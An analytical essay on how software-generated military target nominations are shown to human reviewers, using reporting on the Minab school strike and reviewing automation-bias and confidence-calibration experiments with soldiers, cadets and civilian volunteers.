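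In news coverage of Minab, one source can easily look like several. The claim that commanders bypassed warnings appears in Harici, in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), in Common Dreams, and on the website of the television station KEYT, but all four rely on CNN and its three anonymous sources. The Decoder credits the June report on the 2019 note to the Los Angeles Times, which credits Bloomberg, so these are apparently the same report. In March, KSL attributed the figure of 168 children and 14 teachers to Iranian state media. Harici repeated the figure in July without that attribution.

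Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to Bloomberg. Several of them could carry the same old classification from one DIA record, and a count of inputs would then suggest strong agreement. The display should count original sources, for example "4 reports, 1 original source, dated 2013", and let the reviewer trace each report back to its source. Software can do this only if every system keeps the reference to the original source when it copies a report.

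Evidence against a target needs the same treatment. If a reviewer begins with a 95 percent probability that a building is military, an analyst's note that is ten times as likely if the building is civilian lowers the probability to about 66 percent. A school website that is 20 times as likely if the building is civilian lowers it further, to about 9 percent. But if the analyst wrote the note after finding the website, the reviewer should count only the website, which gives about 49 percent. Any of these three results would be reason enough to stop and obtain a new image.

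### The cost of showing everything

If reading six extra fields took a minute per target, the first day's 1,000 or so targets would need about 17 more hours of staff time. That is small compared with the work of planning the strikes. Acting on what staff find in those fields takes much longer.

In a hypothetical list of 3,000 targets, 2,000 records have a warning about their age, and 40 of those also have an unanswered note or conflict with a public map. At half an hour each, checking all 2,000 would take 1,000 hours, or one 12-hour day for about 83 analysts. Checking the 40 would take 20 hours. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's commands, so the larger job might have been possible in the time available. If it was not, staff should have started with the 40, and the screen would have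 to keep showing the other 1,960 as unverified.

The order in which analysts updated the real list made some sense, because a missile launcher's position can be out of date within hours, whereas a naval base stays where it is. But that is also a reason to postpone a strike on a fixed site until someone has checked its function. The planners, however, wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and sailors can leave a base during a delay. This may have justified striking the base on the first day, but it doesn't explain why nobody compared its old outline with a recent image, which would have taken an analyst minutes.

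Secrecy limits what a screen can show. A detailed description of an informant could reveal who the informant is, and many reviewers may not have the clearance to read it. A source descriptor such as "one human source with direct access, last reported 2013" gives reviewers most of what they need without naming anyone. The screen should also show whether two reports share that source, even to reviewers who cannot learn the source's identity.

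The first screen can be short and could link to the full history. For the Minab building, it might have read "naval facility; function last confirmed 2013; basis: inside base walls; open note from 2019". Showing these details only through the link would be risky because reviewers might not open it. Analysts using Lavender could reportedly view the reasons for a prediction but were not always required to.

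The bypassed warnings are the strongest evidence that showing more information is not always enough. The number of approved targets that carried a warning is not public. If most did, commanders could have learned little from "needs revalidation" about which targets were most dangerous to approve, and the specific note from 2019 might have stood out where the general warning did not. If only a few did, the commanders chose to accept a risk that was clearly marked in the database, and a better display would probably not have stopped them.

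## US Army experiments: soldiers and cadets advised by a machine

Commanders reportedly approved the Minab targets despite warnings in the database. Researchers can test how military personnel use a machine's output by giving them its advice about targets whose identity the researchers already know, then counting the mistakes. Few such experiments exist, and most are small. They look for automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which means rejecting the advice when it is right.

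### A box, a bar and ten dots

Gardony and colleagues, supported by a US Army research centre, put 36 active-duty soldiers in a virtual street. In each trial, a uniformed avatar started 50 or 75 metres away and walked briskly towards the soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some avatars wore a pure friendly or enemy pattern, and others wore a pattern that blended the two in ratios as close as 51 to 49. The soldiers also had to watch the windows of nearby buildings for a civilian.

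Every avatar had a box around it, like the ones recognition software draws. In one part of the session, soldiers saw only the box. In another, a bar above the box filled in proportion to the estimated probability that the avatar was an enemy. In the remaining part, a row of ten dots showed the same estimate, so 75 percent appeared as eight filled dots. The researchers expected the dots to work best, because people tend to understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage.

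The estimate changed ten times a second, becoming more certain and accurate as the avatar approached. The researchers borrowed the idea from a type of animated chart that shows uncertainty through movement. Maven's early models produced the same effect by accident, as a flicker that analysts found very distracting.

The analysis covers 29 of the soldiers. Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate, but camouflage and distance did. Soldiers misjudged 48 percent of the avatars with the closest blend and 27 percent of those with a pure pattern. They misjudged 40 percent of those that started far away and 30 percent of those that started nearer.

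The displays seem to have changed which mistakes soldiers made. With only the box, soldiers were cautious about calling a purely patterned avatar an enemy, so their "enemy" answers were wrong less often than their "friend" answers. With the bar and the dots, they remained cautious when the avatar started near but not when it started far away.

| Display (far avatars, pure patterns) | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | 95% interval | "Friend" answers that were wrong |
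|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 6–34% | 38% |
| Bar | 39% | printed as 1–22% | 39% |
| Ten dots | 33% | 20–47% | 37% |

The interval for the bar must be a misprint, because it does not contain 39 percent. The paper gives the same interval for near avatars with only the box, so someone may have copied the wrong row. The 39 percent figure is probably right, since the paper also reports a difference of zero between the error rates for "enemy" and "friend" answers with the bar.

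The other intervals are wide and overlap. The paper compares "enemy" with "friend" answers within each display but does not report a direct test of whether that difference changed between displays. Even with only the box, the interval for the difference runs from 36 percentage points fewer errors among "enemy" answers to 1 point more. The loss of caution is therefore plausible but needs a larger study.

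If the effect is real, it matters a lot for nominations, because the share of "enemy" answers that are wrong is the same measure as the false nomination share. If half the far avatars were enemies, the published rates imply the following results for 100 friends and 100 enemies.

| Display | Friends called enemies | Enemies called friends |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10 | 55 |
| Bar | 39 | 39 |
| Ten dots | 29 | 42 |

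(The assumption fits the data fairly well. It implies that soldiers answered "enemy" for about 36 percent of all purely patterned avatars; the reported figure is 34 percent.) With the bar, soldiers would find 16 more enemies but mistake 29 more friends for enemies.

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust their own eyes when a target is easy to see and trust the machine more when it is not. But the machine's estimates were also least accurate when the avatar was far away. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, in which time a person walking briskly covers about six metres, so a far avatar would still have been nearly 70 metres away. The paper does not report how accurate the estimates were at that distance, so the soldiers may have trusted the display too much or may have made reasonable use of poor advice.

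In an earlier version of the task, soldiers took 15.7 seconds on average to respond. This time they responded faster, partly because the researchers awarded points and added a small chance that an enemy would shoot first. A coding error delayed the recorded responses for far avatars by about a second, so the researchers dropped their analysis of response times. It is therefore unclear whether the displays made soldiers answer sooner. The researchers advise caution in applying their results to real combat.

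Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that a machine's labels had no detectable effect. They showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 film clips each, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly troops. The stranger might hold a rifle or a camera, for example. The cadets had to decide whether to fire a remote weapon. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers think the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels little weight.

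This is compatible with the American result. A cadet who can see a man aiming a rifle hardly needs a label, but a soldier trying to see through camouflage at 70 metres might want help. Reviewers of nominations are often in a worse position than that soldier. If the evidence is a pattern of phone calls, they cannot check the label by eye.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Some older experiments tested whether it helps to tell users how often an aid is right. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian project on preventing friendly fire, which included experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands on a rifle-mounted device. The device sends a laser signal to the person in the sights, and a friend's helmet transponder replies if it is working. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

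The chance that someone who does not reply is an enemy depends on the mix of people in the area. Suppose one friendly transponder in five fails. Among 50 friends and 50 enemies, 10 friends and all 50 enemies would not reply, so 83 percent of those who do not reply would be enemies. Among 90 friends and 10 enemies, 18 friends and all 10 enemies would not reply, so only 36 percent would be enemies. Civilians would lower both figures. A soldier told only that "80 percent of transponders work" would still not know how to treat a missing reply.

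Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them the true reliability, they trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it. But the direct relationship between belief and reliance was weak, so some people probably relied on the aid much more or less than their own estimate of its reliability justified.

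To decide what counts as appropriate reliance, the team used signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple error rate mixes together. One is how well a person can tell enemies from friends, called sensitivity. The other is how much evidence the person wants before answering "enemy", called response bias. If $H$ is the share of enemies the person correctly engages and $F$ the share of friends the person wrongly engages, the standard measure of sensitivity is

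$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who guesses has a $d'$ of zero.

The best response bias depends on how common enemies are and how bad each mistake would be. The soldier should engage only if what he sees is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{enemy})} \times \frac{\text{cost of engaging a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}$$

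In the example with equal numbers of friends and enemies, 10 friends and 50 enemies fail to reply. If both mistakes were equally bad, $\beta$ would be 0.2. In the mostly friendly area it would be 1.8, so the soldier should demand nine times as much evidence after the same missing reply. If engaging a friend were ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the two values would be 2 and 18. A soldier who engages on less evidence than the relevant $\beta$ after a missing reply is relying on the aid too much, regardless of how much he says he trusts it.

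For far avatars in Gardony and colleagues' results, the rough figures give a $d'$ of about 1.2 with the box, 0.6 with the bar and 0.8 with the dots. The bar and dots may therefore have made soldiers worse at telling friends from enemies as well as less cautious, although the intervals are wide here too.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles had an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. Both the amount of light and the aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged.

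Asking users whether they trust an aid is a poor way to find out whether it helps them. In one of the Canadian experiments, changing how the aid was activated and how it gave its answer affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), 140 civilians searched pictures for tanks with the help of icons that were sometimes wrong. Icons placed over houses hurt performance more than missing icons did, and errors did more harm when the objects were far away. Participants' ratings of trust and workload changed much less than their performance. An army that evaluated a display by asking reviewers whether they liked it could therefore miss a serious problem.

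### How to display reliability

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways of showing a combat identification aid's reliability. In one design, the symbol broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and participants who saw it became better at telling enemies from friends. According to Bryant, the team's participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were shown separately.

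The two findings concern different parts of the decision. A fading symbol might help a reviewer separate right nominations from wrong ones, while a combined symbol makes it harder to overlook "60 percent" when reading "launcher". Gardony and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated fuzziness as the most intuitive sign of uncertainty, ahead of colour, size and transparency. But they warn that applying such effects to the box around a target could make the box harder to see. The reviewer might then miss the targets that most need checking.

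A display can also make users search for the uncertainty. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing the probabilities behind a target's identity on a tactical map. One showed them in a label beside the target, while the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see them. Users understood the situation better with the label. The sample was small and the study compared only two designs, but the result supports keeping the most important doubts about a nomination on the first screen.

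However clear the display, a badly calibrated probability will still mislead the soldier who reads it.

### West Point cadets and an adviser still in testing

Kahn and colleagues ran the most directly relevant study of automation bias in the American military. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, an online task that took a median of 12 minutes. The cadets classified each aircraft as friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to view each partly obscured aircraft.

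In most rounds, the cadets gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. A note could describe either adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, or as still being tested and trained. The researchers compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These people were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

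The cadets paid attention to the notes. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference in either group. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

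Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. By the paper's count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent.

These percentages are shares of all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, including those in which the advice was right. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. Both rates are about twice the headline figures, though the cadets' rate is still about half the civilians'.

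The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because they seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The paper describes the analysis as covering advice that contradicted that answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four ninths of them with algorithmic advice, should produce about 524 trials in total, and the paper counts 516. Advice that is right half the time would contradict only about half of the first answers. If agreeing trials were included, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", received the advice "friendly" and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

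A rough correction assumes that the cadets' first answers in the easier rounds were right as often as their practice answers, which was 77 percent of the time. On that assumption, about 59 of the roughly 258 trials with right advice began with a wrong answer. The cadets changed 29 of those answers and kept about 30, so they rejected about half of the right advice that contradicted them. The civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, so on the same assumption they rejected about 80 percent of such advice. If 65 percent of their first answers were right, they rejected a little over 70 percent. The cadets may therefore have been less averse to good advice than the civilians, although the paper reports no difference.

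The practice scores also make it less clear why the cadets did better. The civilians scored barely above chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer against an adviser. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, rather than because they understood AI better. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years later than the civilians and received a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the difference.

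### What test history should tell a reviewer

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the notes as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response does show that the cadets read the notes and treated them as evidence. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was right separately from the note, so advice from an "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than advice from one still in testing, and heeding the note could not have improved anyone's accuracy.

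It might even have reduced it. Suppose a cadet is right 77 percent of the time, an adviser is right 50 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the cadet is still right 77 percent of the time. The best general policy in this experiment was to ignore the advice. The paper mentions feedback only in the practice rounds, so cadets had little chance of discovering this. They responded sensibly to what the researchers had told them.

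In general, if the reviewer is right with probability $a$ and the adviser with probability $r$, and there are only two possible answers, then

$$P(\text{adviser right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{r(1-a)}{r(1-a) + (1-r)a}$$

A better experiment would make the notes informative. Suppose the tested adviser were right 90 percent of the time and the untested one 60 percent. A cadet who is right 77 percent of the time would disagree with the tested adviser in about 28 percent of trials, and the adviser would be right in 73 percent of those. The cadet would disagree with the untested adviser in about 45 percent of trials, and that adviser would be right in only 31 percent of those. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, the cadet should always switch to the tested adviser's answer and never to the untested one's. The ideal switching rates would be 28 and 0 percent, much further apart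 than the cadets' actual rates of 8.5 and 4.6 percent.

"Extensively tested" describes how much work the developers did but leaves out the result. A program that got 600 of 1,000 test images right could still be called extensively tested. The Air Force program did well on its first data before it failed on overhead images. A more useful note would be "right on 900 of 1,000 aircraft with one feature hidden; not tested in fog". The Canadian experiments support this, since participants relied on the aid more appropriately once they knew how often it was right in the task they were doing.

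The formula also requires the reviewer's accuracy, which few reviewers can know without keeping a record. A reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time should usually defer to an adviser that is right 80 percent of the time, but a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time should not. An army could test each analyst on images with known answers and score the results separately by condition, such as snow or viewing angle. The comparison does not apply when the reviewer has a specific reason to disagree, such as a report that the building is now a school.

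### From ten aircraft to a day's nominations

In these experiments, people could usually form their own judgment before following the machine. The cadets at West Point had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. But a reviewer of nominations starts with the machine's answer, since the target is on the screen only because the machine proposed it. An army could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the reviewer has described the object. At 10 seconds each, 1,000 nominations would take less than three hours of staff time. This would work for pictures of vehicles, but not for a name drawn from a database.

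The West Point adviser was also wrong half the time. Real targeting software might be wrong in one nomination out of ten, which would give reviewers long runs of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The 8.3 percent rate for cadets could therefore underestimate the rate for staff who have just accepted fifty correct nominations in a row. The cadets' rate also comes from rounds in which they could check the answer by eye.

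None of the experiments reproduces a long shift. The West Point task had ten rounds and the Australian one had 12 clips, while a reviewer working at Maven's reported capacity would assess nominations all day, with less than three minutes for each. Gardony and colleagues' session lasted about an hour and a half, but they still discarded 16 blocks of trials in which soldiers' eye data suggested drowsiness. Discarding such data is normal, but an army that plans to have staff review targets for 12 hours would most want to know how drowsy soldiers perform.

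Expectations can also change what people see. In another part of the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a virtual village after reading a short briefing. When the briefing mentioned a general threat, they mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies slightly more often, while their success in finding real enemies did not change significantly. The effect on mistakes was marginal, but a warning from a commander who had lost soldiers to rocket fire that morning would probably create much stronger expectations than a few lines of text.

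Pressure can also make people reject a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment. Training reviewers to be suspicious of every machine output would not have helped in that case.

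The participants in these studies also had no superior officer waiting for a list of approved targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individual judgment would not detect a mistake caused by such a procedure. They suggest testing teams instead. A team experiment could include a commander who wants 100 approvals by noon and measure whether reviewers report fewer doubts.

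An army could learn more from its own reviewers by adding known errors to their normal work and blocking those nominations from reaching a weapon. If staff approved 20 of 200 planted errors over several weeks, the estimated error rate would be 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Planting half the errors in the first hours of a shift and half in the last would help show the effect of fatigue. A rise from 5 approvals among the 100 early errors to 15 among the 100 late ones would be unlikely by chance. Some planted errors should be visible in the picture, and others should be detectable only from the source record, such as an old report about a building's use, because reviewers who catch one kind may miss the other.

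## Decision experiments outside the military: when calibrated confidence helps

None of the experiments with soldiers and cadets varied whether the machine's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Civilian researchers have come closer, mostly with paid volunteers who judged photographs, medical images or short descriptions of people. Accurate confidence scores usually helped the volunteers a little, but in some studies inaccurate scores helped more.

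### Gains from showing a score

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) checked the quality of their uncertainty estimates before showing them to anyone, which makes *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* a useful baseline. They asked 445 online volunteers to read short descriptions of people and make a two-way choice about each, such as whether a student would pass or fail. One group had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its uncertainty. Each volunteer judged 40 test cases and learned the right answer after each one. The model was right about 76 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the topic.

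Seeing the prediction raised accuracy a lot, and seeing the uncertainty raised it a little more. Judging by the paper's test statistics, the second gain was about a quarter the size of the first, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Volunteers who saw the uncertainty were also better at knowing when they were right. But the researchers used the true answers to prepare the uncertainty estimates, which an army can't do for a new target, so the result shows what very good estimates might achieve.

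A second experiment, with 600 volunteers, tested a needle against a row of dots, and a single estimate against a range. No design was clearly better than another.

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) used scores taken directly from an image-recognition model. Its 201 volunteers named plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with the model's ranked suggestions. Volunteers who saw only the suggestions got 52 percent of their final answers right, while those who also saw a probability beside each suggestion got 57 percent right. Seeing the probabilities did not significantly raise volunteers' confidence. However, the paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a bar graph of uncertainty had no effect.

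Always choosing the model's first suggestion would have been right 59 percent of the time, more often than either group was. Marusich and colleagues also found that few volunteers did better than the model: 2 of 150 who saw only its predictions, 7 of 148 who also saw its uncertainty, and 34 of 600 in the second experiment. The researchers think this is because the people and the model had the same information.

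### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a sensible person with useful information of their own may still be unable to make the best use of a perfectly calibrated confidence score.

Suppose software labels 200 buildings as military, half with a score of 80 percent and half with 70 percent. The reviewer has a recent photograph of each building, which the software did not use. She is confident in a label if the photograph fits it and doubtful otherwise. She doubts some labels because she sees a playground, and others because haze hides the building.

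| Score | Recent photograph | Reviewer | Buildings | Really military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Fits the label | Confident | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| 80% | Shows a playground | Doubtful | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 70% | Fits the label | Confident | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 70% | Hidden by haze | Doubtful | 50 | 30 (60%) |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the first hundred buildings and 70 of the second hundred are military. The reviewer's confidence is also informative. Of the 130 buildings she is confident are military, 116 (89 percent) are, compared with 34 of the 70 she doubts (49 percent).

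Now suppose she has to say whether each label is right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Accepting every label, as the software does, gives 150 correct answers. Accepting only those she is confident about gives 152. The best policy is to accept every label except those on the 20 buildings with playgrounds, which gives 162.

She is unlikely to find that policy if she thinks only in terms of the two confidence levels, because it would require her, when in doubt, to accept labels that score 70 percent and reject those that score 80. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a reviewer rational if, other things being equal, a higher score never makes her less willing to accept a label. A reviewer who follows that rule can get at most 152 right here, no more than she would without the score.

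What she needs is a score that is aligned with her own confidence. Let $h$ be her confidence before she sees the score, $b$ the score, and $Y=1$ mean that the label is right. Alignment requires that whenever $h \le h'$ and $b \le b'$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b')$$

If both the reviewer and the machine are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, labels in the first group must be right at least as often. The doubtful cases in the table break this rule, because the share that is military falls from 60 to 20 percent as the score rises from 70 to 80. When the rule holds, there is always a rational policy that is also the best one.

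Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to do this by calibrating the score separately at each level of human confidence, a form of multicalibration. The reviewer would state her confidence first. If she were doubtful, the screen would show 20 percent where it had shown 80, and 60 percent where it had shown 70, so a higher score would again mean that the label was more likely to be right. She would need to know that the new score already accounts for her doubt. Otherwise she might see 60 percent, remember the haze, and lower it again.

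The table also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to let the reviewer record "this looks wrong" and "I can't tell" as separate answers. The difficulty comes from combining them. A reviewer who sees a playground would probably reject the label whatever the score, because she knows why she doubts it. If "looks wrong" were the lower of the two levels, the four groups would satisfy the alignment rule without any change to the score.

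### Tests of aligned scores

The evidence from real decisions is weaker than the proof. In the 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgments by 471 Americans, who stated their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. They dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed people's incomes. Advice improved their judgments in all four tasks, but they did better than the classifier alone only on cities, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs. On paintings, the classifier ranked a random true case above a random false one 86.7 percent of the time. People did so 72.7 percent of the time alone and 82.0 percent with its advice.

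Four tasks are too few to establish the cause, since cities may differ from paintings in many other ways. The researchers also note that misalignment and ordinary miscalibration tended to occur together.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment with 703 people. In each round of a card game, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw the machine's calibrated confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. The researchers paired each confidence level with two kinds of pile, one redder than that level implied and one less red. To create misalignment, they showed one group of participants too few red cards from the redder piles and too many from the others.

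When participants' first guesses were poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. The groups had seen different cards, so this difference partly reflects the quality of the participants' own information. A fourth group saw the same kind of misleading cards as the misaligned group, but with scores recalibrated to match people's confidence. This is a fairer test of what a developer could change, and the gain over the misaligned group was only about 2 points. Recalibration had reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, so a better correction might help more.

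### What the human has to add

A human and a machine together can do better than either alone only if the human has information that the machine lacks and knows when it matters. In the example, the reviewer should overrule the score when the photograph shows a playground, but not when it is full of haze. A reviewer who rejects both kinds of building loses the machine's help on the hazy ones.

The plant and animal experiment hints at this. Volunteers said they knew more about animals, and unaided they identified 48 percent of the animals and 27 percent of the plants. With the model's suggestions and probabilities, they identified 63 percent of the animals, compared with 62 percent for the model alone, and 53 percent of the plants, compared with 58 percent for the model. A one-point lead on 13 animal photographs proves little, but Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues also cite a 2020 study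 by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which found that showing uncertainty improves accuracy only if users know enough to complement the machine.

Another approach is to use the more confident answer, whether it comes from the person or the machine. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* with 100 volunteers and analysed the results of 80. Each volunteer drove two simulated robots, judged which responded with less delay, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A simulated adviser, right 70 percent of the time, then gave its own answer and confidence. The volunteer then made a final choice, and the researchers compared it with the answer that had the higher confidence rating.

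With a good adviser, the more confident answer was right 64 percent of the time, and the volunteer's final choice was right 60 percent of the time. Elsewhere, the paper reports that choosing the more confident answer was right 75 percent of the time with the same adviser and 70 percent with a poor one. It does not explain the difference between 64 and 75 percent, though the lower figure may cover only cases where the volunteer and the adviser disagreed.

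The paper also uses "calibration" to mean the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. An adviser that is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, but its score can't help anyone decide which of its answers to accept. If an adviser instead reports 99 percent when right and 98 percent when wrong, its scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but it would overrule nearly every human, including those who had noticed its errors.

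Letting the more confident party decide therefore works only if the program's score separates right answers from wrong ones and is on the same scale as the human's confidence. The Air Force program stated 90 percent confidence but was right only a quarter of the time, and under this rule it would have overruled an analyst who was 80 percent sure. In targeting, the rule would also take the decision away from the reviewer. An army could still use the rule to send disagreements to a second person.

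### When a wrong score works better

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people, in some situations, made better decisions with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent and averages that with a machine's calibrated 80 percent. They end up at 65 percent. If the machine displayed 95 percent instead, they would end up at about 73 percent, which is closer to 80.

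Exaggerating the score would be a dangerous solution for targeting. A colleague who already follows the machine closely would become far too confident, and anyone who later read the file would see a number that had never matched the software's accuracy.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, published in November 2026, reports a contrary result on a different question, whether seeing a machine's confidence improves people's judgment once the machine is gone. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first practised with the right answers, then saw predictions from a model that was 94 percent accurate, and finally judged new cells alone. Some saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw calibrated probabilities or just the predicted category.

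Only the overcautious display improved people's calibration. Their calibration error, on a standard measure where zero is perfect, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 in that group and hardly changed in the others. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The novices began by giving far too many answers near 0 or 100 percent, and they seem to have learned from the overcautious display mainly to be less extreme. A calibrated display for a 94 percent accurate model could not have this effect, because most of its scores have to be near 0 or 100.

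This does not contradict Marusich and colleagues, who measured decisions made with the machine's help. It suggests an army may want one display for training analysts and another for reviewing nominations. The training display would need a clear label so that nobody used its scores in real work.

Working with a machine can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (November 2025) studied this with the machine as an adviser, an equal partner and a decision-maker under human supervision. It found that people's self-confidence moved towards the machine's average confidence and stayed there. This worsened calibration for the majority, who had been overconfident to begin with. A reviewer who has spent months with software that usually reports 90 percent confidence may therefore start to feel 90 percent sure without having seen any more evidence. If the machine's score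 had been recalibrated to suit her earlier self-confidence, it would then be out of date.

### Showing evidence, asking first and withholding advice

The closest comparison of a score with evidence comes from Lee and Tok, who recruited 19 health professionals and 10 students and analysed results from 27 of them. The participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and rated the quality of the movement. In one condition they saw the model's probability, and in the other they saw how far the case was from typical examples of each rating and could open similar cases. They made the right decision 74 percent of the time with the distances and examples, and 66 percent with the probability.

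About half of that gap existed before participants saw the model's output. Their unaided judgments were 71 percent correct on the cases in the distance condition and 67 percent correct on those in the probability condition. After the advice, accuracy rose by about 3 points in the distance condition and fell by about 1 point in the probability condition. The advantage of showing distances and examples was therefore probably closer to 4 points than 8.

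Lee and Tok also report that distance scores were much better at finding cases that needed a human. They replaced the model's answer with a therapist's whenever its score fell below a threshold, and averaged the results over thresholds from 0 to 1. On a standard measure of accuracy, the distance method reached 94 percent and the probability method 83 percent. But their published formula keeps distance scores below about 0.73 with two classes, and lower with more. At any higher threshold, the therapist answered every case, so the distance method's result was automatically perfect. The distance method may still be better, but a fair test would send the same number of cases to the therapist under each method.

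These results give some reason to show a reviewer evidence as well as a score, especially evidence she can compare with what she knows, but they are not a reason to drop the score. Eleven participants preferred the numerical version, nine preferred the distances and examples, and seven had no preference. One participant said the number drew attention to doubtful cases.

Many researchers ask for a first judgment before showing the machine's answer, but none of the studies described here varied the order. Marusich and colleagues showed the advice immediately, and Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues asked for a judgment first. Both found a gain, but their tasks were too different to compare. A first judgment records what the reviewer thought before the machine could influence her, and aligned scores can't work without it. But it may also make her less willing to change her mind. In the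 plant and animal study, people's confidence before and after advice was strongly correlated (0.72), which the researchers interpret as anchoring on the first answer.

If a nomination's label is hidden until the reviewer has described the object, the reviewer still knows that the software nominated it. An army could hide that too by mixing in objects the software had passed over, and revealing which were nominations only after the reviewer had described them. With equal numbers of both, reviewers would have twice as many objects to describe, but the army would also learn how often they see a military object where there is none.

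Withholding advice makes sense when people do better without it. The therapists in Lee and Tok's study were 80 percent correct unaided and 77 percent correct after seeing the model's output with distances and examples, while the less experienced participants improved from 66 to 72 percent. The model was right in 10 of every 14 cases, or 71 percent, so the therapists had less to gain from it. However, the nine therapists judged 14 cases each, for a total of 126 decisions, so a loss of 3 points is only about four decisions.

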